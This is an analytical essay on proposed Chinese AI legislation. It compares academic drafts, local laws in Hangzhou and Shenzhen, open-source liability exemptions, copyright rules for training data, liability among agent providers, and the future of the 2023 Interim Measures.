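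The Nanjing draft bans some uses, including terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. A ban makes sense where almost nobody has a good reason for the activity, but it would not work for an ability with legitimate uses, such as finding security flaws. For that kind of ability, a licence would at least let officials ask who will have access and under what conditions.

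#### Open source

The scholars generally favor special treatment for open models, but they disagree about how much a developer must release to qualify. Article 21 of the CASS draft would let developers train open-source models on copyrighted material from the internet unless its creators opt out. Alibaba could then use an online novel to train a Qwen model that it planned to publish, but it could not rely on this article to train the closed Qwen4-Max. A company might get around this limit by training an open model on the novel and using that model's output to train a closed one, so the law would need to address this too.

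The opt-out would also need detailed rules. Some Chinese books already carry a copyright-page notice that forbids AI training, according to Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026). If someone posts the text online without that page, Alibaba may have no way of knowing that the author objected. The CUPL draft is simpler for developers because it allows training on copyrighted material in most cases, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*.

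Zhang Linghan later proposed stricter conditions for exempting open-source developers from liability, in a May 2025 essay with He Jiaxin that AI Safety in China summarised. The model would have to be non-profit, and the developer would have to disclose its data sources and publish a risk assessment as well as the weights, and fix flaws that users report. DeepSeek would probably fail two of these conditions, because it sells access to its models and does not publish its training data. The exemption would protect university projects but few of the models that businesses use.

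The Supreme People's Court has already moved towards an exemption. Under its September 2026 opinion, courts may find that a developer is not liable for someone else's misuse if it released some of the code modules needed for AI development as free, open-source software and publicly explained their functions and safety risks. The lawyer You Yunting checked several Chinese models in *最高院出台新规* (2026) and found that their licences did not meet the requirement to explain functions and risks. The licences of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B disclaim responsibility but do not describe what the models are for or how they might cause harm.

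You Yunting expects the companies to update their terms soon. He may be too pessimistic about their present position, because the passage he quotes does not require the explanation to be in the licence, and a judge might accept one in a model card or technical paper. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers DeepSeek's main models, because "some of the code modules" is an odd description of a complete set of trained weights. A statute could easily clarify this.

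#### Who pays, and who gets access

The Zhejiang scholars' second version deals mainly with agents. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) describes its liability rules in some detail. Each company would be responsible for the part of the system it controls. If an agent built on Kimi paid a restaurant twice, investigators would ask whether the agent sent the instruction twice or the payment service carried it out twice, and whether each company had taken precautions. The companies would share the cost according to their fault, control and contribution to the loss.

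The user would not have to work out which of four companies made the mistake before complaining. The company that provided the service directly would have to accept the complaint, even if it blamed another company's model. Whoever held the relevant records would normally have to answer a reasonable request for them within 15 working days. This is more practical than a bare right to sue, because an ordinary customer would not know which company to sue.

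Another clause would affect Alibaba more than the other two companies. A business that already lets its own or other companies' agents use an interface would have to publish the conditions for access, and could not, without good reason, treat an applicant worse for being a competitor. Suppose Alibaba let Qwen order meals through an interface on its delivery platform, and Moonshot asked for the same access for Kimi. Alibaba could charge for the extra load or insist on security checks, but it would have to justify a refusal and give Moonshot a way to challenge it.

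The clause has a large gap. If Alibaba offered no interface and Kimi read the screen and imitated a person's clicks, the draft would neither require Alibaba to allow this nor prohibit it. Li Wenlong, who drafted the proposal, also presented voluntary principles for connecting agents across platforms, which suggests the scholars did not think a law could solve the whole problem.

Pan Weijiang, dean of Beihang University's law school, told a conference in Beijing that it would be reasonable for now to base legislation on product liability and tiers of risk, according to Cao Jingrui's *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026). The Supreme People's Court instead chose a fault test for chatbots, so a statute based on Pan's approach could make DeepSeek liable in cases it would now win.

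### One law soon, or separate rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng thinks China should continue to make separate rules first and pass a unified law once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing rules work in practice. He gave Legal Daily three reasons. Small, fast rules have worked well so far. AI's uses are so varied that a law covering them all might contain little but vague principles. And court cases and local laws can provide examples for a later national law.

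Two more sceptical articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology, AI Safety in China reported. The concern about rigidity is serious, because a law that had defined powerful models by their number of parameters in 2023 might already have needed amending. But lawmakers can avoid this particular problem by putting the duty in the statute and letting a ministry update the threshold.

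The main argument for moving faster is that it would give companies certainty. Yu Fei, a vice-president of CUPL, told the Beijing conference that systematic legislation should set out companies' duties and liability. In his view, scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear responsibility make compliance more expensive. Scholars interviewed by Caixin said the first Zhejiang draft responded to companies' complaints about compliance work.

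In 2024, the editors of a journal that published Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) wrote that faster legislation had become the mainstream academic view, but that the law's aims, structure and rules remained highly controversial. This disagreement may explain why support for a law has produced little legislation. Scholars can more easily agree that China needs an AI law than settle specific rules, such as whether novelists should be paid for the use of their work.

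Zhi's argument is convincing for problems specific to one industry. A rule for self-driving cars needs details that would be useless to a chatbot company. The argument is less convincing for questions that arise across industries, such as who is liable when several companies contribute to a mistake, whether developers may train on copyrighted books, and whether officials can demand tests before a company publishes weights. Departmental rules rank too low to settle some of these questions. Zhi himself lists data rights and liability among the main gaps.

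A short law could give both sides much of what they want. Chen Kun, the Nanjing draft's lead author, has proposed a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the government's own use of AI. Dai Xin, the Peking University scholar, wants legislation to focus on a framework for who decides what and by which procedure. Wang may have had a similar law in mind when adding the word "basic" at a press conference, but a single word is weak evidence, especially as Wang also called the legislation "comprehensive".

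### Local laws as trials

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI laws in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling report in *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article for the magazine Liaowang, that many more provinces and cities are now working on their own. By mid-October, lawmakers in Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun reviewing bills, and Guangzhou's was close to its third review. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had asked for public comments on their drafts and expected to send them to local lawmakers soon.

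Hangzhou's draft matters most here because DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in the city. The Hangzhou development and reform commission, the local counterpart of the NDRC, wrote the draft and opened it to public comment until 27 August 2026. It is the first in China to give open source its own chapter, according to Huang Jiahuan's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节* (2026). The chapter covers open-source developer communities, foundations, licences and checks that companies comply with those licences.

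The draft also proposes graded safety assessments for open-source AI, protection from liability for open-source data, and a modest expansion of fair use for training data. DeepSeek could benefit from all three. A graded assessment might let it publish a small model after a few checks but require thorough testing of its strongest model. The city could learn which tests are affordable and whether they find problems, and national lawmakers could use the results.

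The copyright proposal is less promising as a trial because national law governs copyright. Hangzhou cannot give DeepSeek a defence that the Copyright Law does not allow. City officials could be more lenient, but a novelist could still sue, and a judge would have to apply the national statute. Hangzhou's law would also need approval from Zhejiang province's legislature, which would check that it did not conflict with higher laws.

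Hangzhou would also require companies that provide algorithms to assess the algorithms' fairness and explainability, and to tell users the basics of how they work and what their limits are. In fields such as healthcare and finance, Jiangsu's draft would let people whose rights an algorithm might affect ask the provider for an explanation they can understand. If Alibaba supplied a loan-approval system to banks in both places, it might need a general description of the system for Hangzhou and a way to explain individual refusals in Jiangsu.

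One such difference is manageable and could even be useful, since officials could compare the results, but twenty would be a good argument for a national law. They would also be a heavier burden for a start-up such as Moonshot if it sold its models across the country, though Moonshot is based in Beijing and would have less contact with Hangzhou's scheme.

How much national lawmakers can learn from local AI laws depends on whether anyone checks the results. Shenzhen's 2022 law, for example, required the city government to publish lists of places where AI could be useful. The city's legislature later inspected how the law was working and found that officials had sometimes put more effort into publishing the lists than into getting AI used. The city took up the legislature's suggestions in later policies. This was a useful trial of how to promote AI, but national lawmakers can learn little from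 it about dangerous models, which few cities have the expertise to test.

People interviewed by Liaowang said that some matters still needed national legislation, including AI companies' responsibilities, citizens' rights, governance across regions and international rules. These are roughly the matters over which local lawmakers have the least power, so waiting for more local experience would not help much.

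### What would happen to the Interim Measures

A comprehensive law could keep the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on public generative AI services, to fill in the details of broader duties. It could instead copy their main duties into the statute, which would give those duties higher legal rank, or repeal the measures and let the CAC write new rules. A basic law like Nanjing's would probably leave much of the existing system alone, while a long law would be more likely to absorb parts of it.

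Leaving the Measures in place would change the least for the companies. Even if the new law had no filing requirement, Moonshot would still have to file Kimi, because the Measures are also based on older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. Moonshot would have to read the new law and the Measures together until the CAC amended its rules, which could be confusing if the new law defined a provider or a service differently.

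Turning the rules into a statute would make a bigger difference in court. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted by Procuratorate Daily, explained that judges can use the Measures to help decide what care a company should have taken, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or whether someone has infringed it. If lawmakers put a clear rule on training data into a statute, both DeepSeek and a novelist suing it could rely on that rule directly.

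A statute would help most with filing. Filing works much like a licence, but under China's Administrative Licensing Law a ministry cannot create a licence through a departmental rule. The legislature could solve this by openly making filing a licence. The CAC would then generally have to decide within 20 working days, give written reasons for a refusal and tell the company how to challenge it. Moonshot would have a right to an answer, but it might still wait for months because time spent on tests and expert reviews would not count towards the deadline.

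Alternatively, the legislature could turn filing into a notification, so that a company could launch a chatbot as soon as it had submitted its documents. That would reduce the burden on developers and give regulators more time for the most capable models. But the CAC would lose a check on political content that it is unlikely to give up willingly.

The national law could also cover AI that a company does not offer to the public. The Measures exempt such AI, but that exemption would not bind the legislature, which could regulate a model that Alibaba used internally or weights that DeepSeek published without offering a chatbot. Lawmakers could exempt ordinary research and still require tests, reporting and protection against theft for the few models capable of serious harm.
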